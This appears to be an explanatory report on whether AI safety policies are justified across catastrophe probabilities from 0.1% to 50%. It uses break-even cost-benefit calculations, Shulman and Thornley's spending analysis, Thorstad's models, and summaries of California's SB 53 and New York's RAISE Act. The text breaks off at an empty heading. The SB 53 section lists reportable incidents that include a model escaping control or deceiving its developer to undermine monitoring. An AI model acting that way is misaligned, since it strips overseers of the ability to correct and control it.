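# Do AI safety policies stay justified whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% or 50%?

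## The claim, and how to test it

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone or nearly everyone, or leave humanity permanently powerless. This catastrophe probability is informally called P(doom). Published estimates range from below 0.1% to near certainty. Proposals for lowering the risk also vary widely, from laws that make developers report accidents to an international halt on building more capable systems. Many advocates of such policies hold that the exact probability matters little, because a loss this large justifies the same precautions whether its chance is 0.1% or 50%.

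The best-known public warning gives no probability. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers, along with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed one sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In his sceptical essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman says the alarm could grow into a movement that demands a halt to AI research. But signing the sentence doesn't commit anyone to a halt, because people who agree that a risk is a priority can still disagree about nearly everything that should follow.

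### Three versions of the claim

The forum post *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* states the claim plainly. It argues that the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI (extinction, or a collapse with no recovery) is plausibly above 1%. Even 1% this century would make AI the most important existential risk, since nuclear war, pandemics and other such risks seem to fall below that. The post concludes that knowing where the number lies between 1% and 99% would not change priorities much. It also argues that anywhere in that range, people need to try as many approaches to AI safety as possible, and quickly. It challenges readers to name a project they would firmly exclude at 1–10% and include at 90–99%.

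In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that even a small near-term chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, warrants urgent research and precautionary measures. He reasons that nothing in principle prevents superintelligence, that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it arriving within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive its arrival. Someone who puts the chance of arrival at 1%, and the chance that disaster would follow at one in ten, has a catastrophe probability of 0.1%, and the argument still applies to them. Chappell leaves open what form the precautions should take.

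These arguments support different claims. The priority claim is that AI deserves more attention than other risks. The caution claim is that some precaution makes sense. The same-precautions claim is that one list of precautions, carried out to the same extent, is right at any probability from 0.1% to 50%. The forum post makes a decent case for the priority claim above 1%, but the case is weaker at 0.1%, where AI might no longer deserve the most attention. Chappell argues for the caution claim, which is hard to deny at any probability above zero because some precautions impose almost no burden. Neither argument establishes the same-precautions claim, which is the only one of the three that would justify a legislature in ignoring the probability.

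A commenter who works on prioritisation disagreed sharply with the forum post, and would rather have robust, credible probabilities than billions of dollars for risk reduction. The commenter wrote that forecasts determine budgets and can also settle whether an intervention helps or harms. For example, a government deciding whether to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most mental work, has to weigh the harm from a rival getting there first against the chance that its own haste causes an accident. The post's author replied that any risk above 1% should already make companies and governments very cautious, but accepted another person's amendment that precision beyond an order of magnitude doesn't matter. The range from 0.1% to 50% spans a factor of 500, nearly three orders of magnitude, so the amended claim does not cover it.

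People who disagree about the risk of catastrophe will disagree more about policy if they reject longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. If trillions of future lives depend on avoiding extinction, almost any precaution that works is justified at a 1% risk, so it doesn't matter much whether the risk is 1% or 99%. Suppose instead that someone limits how far ahead they care, and expects the benefits of AI to be about as large as its harms. At 1%, rules aimed at rare disasters still make sense to this person, but a broad pause or a monopoly for one developer may well do more harm than good. At 99%, stopping AI is justified even if billions of people die because they lack the benefits it would have brought. The level of risk makes the same difference on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

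In practice, few people say at what probability of catastrophe their advice would change. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, another forum post, discusses how precise an estimate decisions require, and whether they depend on a single threshold or on steps such as 0.1%, 1%, 10% and over 50%. Its author knew of no concrete thresholds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had raised his estimate from about 5% to above 10%, but the author could not tell whether any of Carlsmith's recommendations had changed.

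### Where 0.1% and 50% come from

The clearest source for the low end is an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (March 2024) describes eight weeks of reading and argument between 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The groups barely converged, even though they could summarise each other's arguments well.

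At the high end, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Holden Karnofsky, a longtime funder of AI safety work, at 50% and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%. It also lists people outside the 0.1% to 50% range, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. In September 2026, CBS News reported a figure from inside a leading AI company in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

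Group estimates from 2026 mostly fall between 0.1% and 50%. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the views of a standing panel of experts. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) surveyed 111 security specialists. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a survey question that 1,321 AI researchers had answered in 2023, and compared the two sets of answers.

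| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics (Forecasting Research Institute) | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | Median 0.12% |
| Concerned experts (same study) | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | Median 20% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% |
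| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | Same | By 2100 | Median 10% |
| AI researchers (Kauk) | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | None stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Language models (Kauk) | Same | None stated | Median 10% |
| Security specialists (Institute for Security and Technology) | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 million | By 2050 | 40% of them gave 5% or more |

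The death tolls differ by a factor of several hundred, and the periods differ too, so a figure from one row cannot be used in a policy calculation about another row's catastrophe.

### The break-even test

Let *p* be the catastrophe probability over a stated period, *r* the share of that risk which a policy removes, *V* the value of what the catastrophe would destroy, and *C* the cost of the policy. The policy lowers the probability from *p* to *p* × (1 − *r*), a drop of *p* × *r*. That drop is the risk reduction, in percentage points. Multiply it by *V* to get the expected benefit, and the policy pays when

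*p* × *r* × *V* > *C*

Divide both sides by *r* × *V* and the result is the break-even probability, the point at which expected benefits equal costs:

*p*\* = *C* / (*r* × *V*)

This requires *V* to be in dollars. Governments already price small reductions in the risk of death with the value of a statistical life, about $10 million per death averted in the United States. It measures what people would pay to reduce small risks to themselves, not what a particular person is worth. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

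In an example with invented figures, a country has 100 million people and values each life at $10 million, for a total of $1,000 trillion. A policy costs $100 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk that AI kills everyone there over some period. The break-even probability is $100 billion divided by a hundredth of $1,000 trillion, which is 1%.

| Catastrophe probability | Risk reduction (percentage points) | Expected deaths averted | Expected benefit | Cost per death averted |
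| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1,000 | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 1% | 0.01 | 10,000 | $100 billion | $10 million |
| 50% | 0.5 | 500,000 | $5 trillion | $200,000 |

If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, the policy costs ten times as much per life saved as the government's own standard allows. If the risk is 50%, it returns fifty times its cost. Whether the policy is justified therefore depends heavily on the risk. If it cost $1 billion instead, it would break even at a risk of 0.01% and be worthwhile across the whole range. At $20 trillion it would not be worthwhile anywhere in the range, so sceptics and people worried about catastrophe could agree to reject it.

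With *r* fixed, a policy's expected benefit is 500 times as large at a 50% risk of catastrophe as at 0.1%. The policy is justified across the whole range if it costs less than the expected benefit at 0.1%, and unjustified across the whole range if it costs more than the expected benefit at 50%. If its cost falls in the wide gap between those values, whether it is justified depends on the risk.

The losses from some policies also depend on the probability of catastrophe. A halt to AI development gives up cures and wealth that would have arrived only if no catastrophe came first. If those benefits are worth *B*, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *B*, and the halt is justified when *p* / (1 − *p*) exceeds *B* / (*r* × *V*). The expected loss is nearly all of *B* when *p* is 0.1% and half of *B* when *p* is 50%. A higher probability therefore strengthens the case for a halt by both raising its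 expected benefit and reducing its expected loss.

### Why a high probability does not mean a large risk reduction

The number *r* measures how much a policy can achieve. It is separate from *p*, and one can rise while the other falls.

In the discussion under *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, the author wrote that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% both multiply the expected value of the future by ten. That is true only of the cut from 99%, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The cut from 10% raises it from 90% to 99%, a gain of a tenth. Both cuts are nine percentage points, so they save the same expected number of people now alive. The author is right that the change in percentage points is what matters, but the same effort may not produce the same change from both starting points.

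Someone might put the risk at 90% because they think nobody can learn in time to make a superintelligence do what its designers intend. For that person, most safety research has an *r* close to zero, so the high probability is no reason to fund it. Someone else might put the risk at 0.1% because they expect governments to step in at the first serious accident, in which case a new law would add little. (The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups disagreed about how well society would respond, among other things.) A critic can also accept Chappell's 1% but dispute *r*, arguing that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist yet.

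Suppose, as a rough model, that a policy cuts the odds of catastrophe (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by a tenth. The probability then falls by about 0.01 percentage points from 0.1%, 0.1 points from 1%, 2.6 points from 50%, and 0.1 points from 99%. If policies work like this, people at 1% and 99% should value one about equally, much as the forum post's author suspected, and people at 50% should value it about 25 times as much. Between 0.1% and 50% the benefit still climbs steadily, by a factor of about 260 instead of 500.

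### Three kinds of flip

A flip is a change in the recommended policy as the probability moves across the range. The simplest kind is a change in whether to act at all. For example, the $100 billion policy above is well worth its cost at 50% but not worth it at 0.1%.

A policy can also be justified at both probabilities but in very different amounts. A research programme may deserve some money at 0.1% and a hundred times more at 50%. Someone who checks only whether the programme is justified at each probability will wrongly conclude that the probability makes no difference. The economist Charles Jones's model of AI safety spending addresses this sort of question about how much to spend.

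The remaining kind is a change of direction, where the best policy at one end of the range is harmful at the other. The obvious case is how fast to develop AI. Someone who expects AI to save many lives may want it sooner if they put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, but would want it later at 50%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch a superintelligence deals with this choice.

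National security specialists already seem to think in these terms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey that asked respondents how probable an AI catastrophe is and at what level of risk they would draw the line on pushing for American leadership in AI. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the probability at or above their own line. Anyone who draws such a line, wherever they put it, accepts that the right policy depends on the probability of catastrophe.

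### Three quantities that move the break-even point

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from choices about small risks, and it gives unrealistic answers for large ones. At $10 million per life, removing a 50% chance of death would be worth $5 million to each person, which is more than most people have. For large reductions in risk, economists instead use willingness to pay, which is the most consumption people would give up for a given reduction. The problem is mild in the example above because, even if the risk of catastrophe is 50%, the policy lowers each person's risk by only half a percentage point, worth $50,000.

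The discount rate is the yearly rate at which future benefits count for less than present ones. At 3% a year, a benefit 25 years away counts for a little under half as much as one today, and a benefit in the year 2100 counts for about a ninth. Discounting therefore raises the break-even probability of any policy whose costs fall now and whose benefits come later. If the catastrophe in the example were 25 years away, the break-even probability would rise from 1% to about 2.1%. This is one reason it matters whether a 10% estimate refers to the next decade or to the rest of the century.

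The risk aversion coefficient describes how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At a coefficient of 1, someone who is twice as rich gets half as much from an extra dollar; at 2, a quarter as much; at 3, an eighth. Above 1, the total value of consumption has a ceiling. At exactly 2, doubling a person's consumption adds as much to their welfare as all further growth could. The coefficient matters whenever a policy trades the wealth that AI might bring against the chance that it kills everyone. If the coefficient is high, even the prospect of unlimited wealth justifies accepting only a small risk of extinction.

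### Acting on an uncertain probability

Many people find both the sceptics and the concerned hard to dismiss. Someone who gives equal weight to 0.1% and 50% should act on the average, which is 0.05% plus 25%, or 25.05%. Almost all of this comes from the higher figure because it is 500 times as large as the lower one. Replacing 0.1% with one in a million still leaves the average at about 25%, whereas lowering 50% to 20% brings it down to about 10%. In the survey of AI researchers, high estimates similarly raise the mean to 16.2%, compared with a median of 5%.

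Even someone who is 90% sure of the 0.1% figure, and gives the other 10% of the weight to the 50% figure, ends up with a risk estimate of about 5%. The $100 billion policy in the example breaks even at a probability of 1%, so to reject it they would have to give the 50% figure less than 2% of the weight.

Averaging supports the same-precautions claim less than it may seem to. An undecided person can use the average to choose a policy, but someone confident of 0.1% and someone confident of 50% may still want opposite policies. Forecasters combining different people's estimates often average the logarithms of the odds instead, which gives about 3% for these two figures. The plain average also assumes that *r* is the same in both cases. If the policy would work in the world where the risk is 0.1% and fail completely in the world where it is 50%, all of its expected benefit comes from the 0.1%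 case.

An average can also hide how much anyone knows. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that a stated 25% may mean that the evidence is complete and favours survival by three to one. It may also mean that there is hardly any evidence, so that less than 1% of the weight is divided between survival and catastrophe, still at three to one, and the rest represents ignorance. The two cases give the same answer for a policy that a government must accept or reject today and whose effect is the same in both. The answers can differ when the government can wait or learn. Under near-total ignorance, new evidence could move the 25% a long way in either direction, so research that might settle the matter is worth more, and so is a policy that the government can later undo.

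## Government spending on preventing catastrophes, counting only people now alive

Governments routinely compare the cost of a road barrier or an air-pollution rule with the value of the lives it saves. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make the same comparison for measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Shulman was an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Thornley a philosopher at Oxford. Their chapter appeared in the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), but they conclude that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all.

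Shulman and Thornley cite the judge Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004) as a precedent for their argument. They are more critical of Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), which they cite as an example of counting the benefits on longtermist assumptions and then applying the cost limits that governments use for ordinary life-saving. They argue that most citizens would find the total cost unacceptable if governments funded everything that passed such a test.

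### Risks, measures and costs

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which includes disasters well short of extinction. They take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020). For the next hundred years, Ord estimates a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. The AI figure is the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that such AI would lead to an existential catastrophe.

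If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of catastrophe over the century, or about 1.85% a decade if the risk stays constant. World population should stay under 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. Each American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in a catastrophe over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative, and they accept that the danger may be lower this decade than in later ones.

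Most of the measures they propose concern disease. They include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, safer laboratories, and a "Nucleic Acid Observatory" to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. They also suggest taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, among other measures against nuclear war. They want the government to fund research on making powerful AI systems do what people intend, on understanding how neural networks work, and on the rules and institutions that should govern AI.

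The Biden administration requested $88.2 billion over five years for biological defence in its 2023 budget, which comes to $176.4 billion over ten. The observatory would cost another $122.4 billion, a stronger Biological Weapons Convention $0.8 billion, the nuclear measures up to $10 billion, and AI safety and governance up to $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley round the total of $319.6 billion up to $400 billion. AI safety and governance would receive about 3% of the $319.6 billion, although AI makes up more than half of the risk in Ord's figures.

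### The value of a 0.1-point risk reduction

Shulman and Thornley expect the package to lower the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit the available evidence, and they judge, without deriving the number, that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000. Since the total risk is 1.85%, the package would have to remove about a twentieth of it.

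| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 5/9 of 0.1 points | About 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value if the benefit came at once | $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if the benefit comes after ten years | Discount at 7% a year | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans alive today | About 80% | $517 billion |

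The package therefore returns about $1.60 for each dollar spent, or $1.30 if only living Americans count. Several of the inputs are deliberately cautious. The calculation values a statistical life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, rather than at the department's main value of $11.8 million. It uses a 7% discount rate, the highest that the White House's regulatory office tells agencies to use. It also puts all the costs at the start and all the benefits at the end, and leaves out foreigners and smaller catastrophes.

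Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the package would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they say gives a benefit more than five times the cost. If each life is also valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. But 0.5 points is more than a quarter of all the risk they estimate for the decade, which is a lot to expect from a package that spends so little on the largest risk.

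The margin is smaller when benefits are counted in years of healthy life instead of lives, as health economists often do. At $100,000 a year, a 0.1-point reduction in risk is worth $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At the older benchmark of $50,000, the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test, though Shulman and Thornley think many of its parts would still pass.

### If the package works less well

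The following table, calculated for this report, repeats Shulman and Thornley's calculation with their inputs, but with the risk reduction ten and a hundred times smaller. The cautious columns use $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate, and the others use $11.8 million and 3%.

| Risk reduction over the decade | American lives saved | Cautious benefit | Return per dollar | Less cautious benefit | Return per dollar |
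| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 points | 181,500 | $646 billion | $1.61 | $1.61 trillion | $4.02 |
| 0.01 points | 18,150 | $65 billion | $0.16 | $161 billion | $0.40 |
| 0.001 points | 1,815 | $6.5 billion | $0.02 | $16 billion | $0.04 |

On the cautious inputs, the package's benefits exceed its cost only if it reduces the risk by more than 0.062 percentage points, or 0.077 points if only Americans now alive count. On the less cautious inputs, the thresholds are 0.025 and 0.031 points. If the true reduction is half the guessed 0.1 points, the package fails this test on the cautious inputs, and if it is a tenth, the package fails on both sets. Nobody can estimate the effect of a vaccine programme on unprecedented disasters to within a factor of ten, so the claim that the package as a whole passes comfortably is too strong.

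We also used the same inputs to calculate a break-even probability, assuming the package removes the same share of the risk however large the risk is. On the cautious inputs, it removes about 5% of the risk and breaks even for living Americans when the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade is 1.4%. On the less cautious inputs, if it removes 27%, as the 0.5-point estimate implies, it breaks even at slightly over 0.1%. Someone who puts the chance at 50% should therefore support the package on either set of inputs. At 0.1%, the package isn't worth funding on the cautious inputs and almost exactly breaks even on the others.

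These percentages cover all three dangers, and most of the money would be well spent even if AI posed no danger. Shulman and Thornley note that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points, about a fifth of the historical rate, is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. So disagreement about AI should have little effect on support for more than nine-tenths of the package.

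The $10 billion for AI is a better test of whether the probability matters. On the cautious inputs and counting only living Americans, it is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000. If the chance of an AI catastrophe over the decade is 0.1%, the research has to remove about 2% of that risk. If the chance is 50%, it has to remove only 0.004%. But the sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 works out at about 0.016% a decade, and at that level the research would have to remove about an eighth of the risk. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that it would. Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025) examines how far spending should go beyond $10 billion.

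### Ord's objection

Ord sympathised with the argument but doubted that it would secure enough funding. Responding to a draft of the chapter, he pointed out that cost-benefit analysis is applied to each extra dollar, whereas Shulman and Thornley apply it to the whole package. If the package's benefits barely exceed its cost, and some measures work better than others, the least effective measures must cost more than they are worth. Suppose the best half of the spending achieves three-quarters of the risk reduction. The first $200 billion then buys $485 billion of benefits, and the second $200 billion only $161 billion. A government that funded only the spending that passed the test would stop well short of the full package.

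The chapter contains a reason to expect this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research might halve the first chance, and the observatory might halve the second. Either alone would cut the risk by half a percentage point, but whichever came second would cut it by only a quarter of a point.

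Ord also thought the case would fail in most other countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and by his estimate its government values a life at about a fifth as much, so the same package would be worth a twenty-fifth as much to Britain. On that basis, the case would fail there even with the inputs that give a ratio of 20 in the United States. He also noted that officials tend to distrust large spending based on speculative numbers.

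Thornley accepted the point about extra dollars, but replied that the draft had used very conservative assumptions and that each measure would plausibly pass on more reasonable ones. He then wrote the paragraph with the more favourable ratios. He added that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high, and that smaller countries could share the costs. Ord answered that agreements to share costs are notoriously hard to reach. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, as a hopeful example. It was worthwhile for the United States even alone, and more so once other countries joined.

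Thornley's reply successfully defends the package as a whole but does not show that every measure in it is worthwhile. That would require a separate estimate of how much each measure reduces risk, and the chapter gives only one figure for all of them. The AI research is the most likely to be worthwhile because it would need to reduce risk only slightly to cover its cost.

### Why they reject longtermism as a basis for policy

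The best-known argument for longtermism is that the future could contain an enormous number of good lives, so losing it would be an overwhelming moral loss. Shulman and Thornley object that many people reject this premise, and that a government that accepted it would have to go much too far, because almost any sacrifice by the present generation would be worth a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction.

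Shulman and Thornley write that such a government could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a very small risk. It could build underground colonies, permanently cut off from everyone else, whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for these it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation could also deprive people of new cures. Voters would not keep such a government in office, and Shulman and Thornley think it would be wrong to impose these policies on them anyway.

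A longtermist case for precaution may hold even if the risk of catastrophe is only 0.1%, but it also supports policies that hardly anyone would accept. Counting only people now alive gives a much more useful test because it can reject a policy.

Ord disputed the charge of excess. He argued that someone can care equally about people in every century and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of its citizens, just as someone can care equally about people in every country without wanting to give everything away. He suggested raising world spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, and perhaps eventually to 1% of world output. He also defended politicians who lead on moral questions before the public is ready, as some did over slavery.

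Thornley agreed that some longtermist arguments avoid extreme conclusions, but said they give a government no rule for when to stop and don't specify how much a measure must lower the risk for each billion dollars it costs. This criticism seems right, though cost-benefit analysis gives a precise answer only if the estimate of the risk reduction is precise.

Shulman and Thornley also think governments would gain little safety by spending more than the ordinary cost-benefit test justifies. The most effective measures against existential risk mostly pass that test already, and once a government has funded those, each additional measure achieves less. But if returns diminish that steeply, Ord's worry about the last dollars in the package becomes harder to answer.

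### Altruistic willingness to pay

Some precautions do almost nothing for people now alive. For example, a refuge that shelters a few thousand people through a catastrophe might let humanity recover, but it would hardly change anyone's own chance of survival, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives it almost no value.

Shulman and Thornley would have the government fund refuges based on what they call altruistic willingness to pay, the amount citizens would give up to uphold their moral commitments. They follow the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argued in 2017 that regulators should count these sums. The Justice Department set some precedent when it assessed rules on access for disabled people. It considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do, and found that even a few pennies each would justify the cost.

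If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on their behalf. That is about 4% of the yearly cost of the main package, but Shulman and Thornley think it would be enough to build extensive refuges. Longtermists could raise the figure by persuading people. In one survey they cite, the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. In return, Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to not pushing governments beyond what citizens are willing to pay.

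### When a high risk makes prevention less valuable

In the arguments so far, a higher probability of catastrophe has made prevention more valuable. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) shows that it can make prevention less valuable for longtermists.

His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and every century the same chance of extinction, *r*. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect *v*/*r* in total, counting this century. That is five centuries' worth of value if *r* is 20%, and 1,000 centuries' worth if *r* is 0.1%. An action that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. Its value is therefore

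*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

The value of reducing the risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving it from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, and neither can be worth more than one century of human life. A reduction of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high, because a dangerous future is shorter on average and there is less of it to save. For example, taking 0.1 points off a risk of 20% has a hundredth of the value of taking 0.1 points off a risk of 0.2%.

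Thorstad finds one good way for longtermists who think the risk is high to justify reducing it. If the danger is temporary, surviving it makes a long and safe future possible. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century from then on. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same action is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares this to a person facing a 20% chance of death each day. Someone who faces it for a weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, but someone who faces it for a year should probably enjoy the time that remains.

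He doubts that wisdom, wealth or settlements in space will make humanity safe soon enough. He leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single controller able to manage the other risks. That possibility is the most important one for anyone who expects superintelligence this century, so his conclusion is less useful to them.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the point to a $250 billion programme that removes 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated in one model that the programme would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad includes the other risks humanity faces and counts only the risk reduction in this century, the cost rises to between $1,800 and $5,000 if the total risk is 1% a century, and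 between $35,000 and $100,000 if it is 20%.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that Thorstad's result requires near certainty that humanity will never bring the risk close to zero, and that nobody can be so sure. A 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one would raise the value of surviving from five centuries' worth to more than 100. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that even a constant risk might be far lower than Thorstad assumes. These replies are strong, but they make the longtermist argument depend on a safe future that may be unlikely.

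None of this has much effect on the argument from present lives, because a person alive today can lose only the rest of one lifetime, however long humanity lasts. The next table, calculated for this report, compares Thorstad's simple model with the case of someone who has 40 years left to live.

| Constant chance of catastrophe per century | Centuries of human life expected after surviving this one's risk | Years expected by a person who has just escaped a catastrophe |
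| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 40.0 |
| 1% | 100 | 39.9 |
| 20% | 5 | 38.3 |
| 50% | 2 | 34.9 |

From top to bottom, what humanity stands to gain falls by a factor of 500, while what the person stands to gain falls by about an eighth. Lasting danger greatly reduces the gain to people now alive only when it is extreme. If the chance of catastrophe were 50% in every decade, someone who survived this decade could expect to live about 13.5 more years. Removing a given share of this decade's risk would then be worth about 170 times as much as it is at 0.1%, instead of 500 times. Thorstad accepts that his argument does little to weaken the case for measures that can be justified by their benefits to people now alive.

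If only people now alive count, preventing catastrophes no longer has overwhelming priority over other good causes. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a rough comparison on a forum, finds that such work is then about as cost-effective as work on problems like global health. Shulman and Thornley's package may be less cost-effective than that. If it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, each life costs $16,000. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. A government that pays $7 million to prevent a death on the road should find the package a bargain, but a donor who cares equally about everyone now alive should buy the nets first.

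## Laws that require AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents

The policies most likely to make sense at both a 0.1% and a 50% risk of catastrophe are those that impose almost no burden. Laws that make AI developers publish their safety plans and report incidents are good candidates. California enacted the first such law in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles it.

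SB 53 replaced a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener wrote and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), SB 1047 would have required outside audits and shutdown mechanisms, and would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "very light-touch".

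### What the laws require

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it tests whether its models could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces the danger, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must follow this framework, review it every year, and publish any important change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of the risk from using its models inside the company.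 Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses. The law sets no safety standard that a model has to meet.

SB 53 sets its threshold for a "catastrophic risk" far below human extinction. The term covers any foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

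Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of a model or tampering with it, if someone dies or suffers injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, if someone dies or suffers injury
- deception by a model to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased

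The law also forbids retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger.

New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and differs mainly in enforcement.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it occurred |
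| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who pays for oversight | The state | Large developers, in shares |
| Who can add new reporting duties | The legislature | The office that enforces the act |

New York's legislature originally approved penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a similar law that also requires annual independent audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

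The laws may change again soon. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a September 2026 order in which Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent checks, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. But a federal Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

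### What compliance costs

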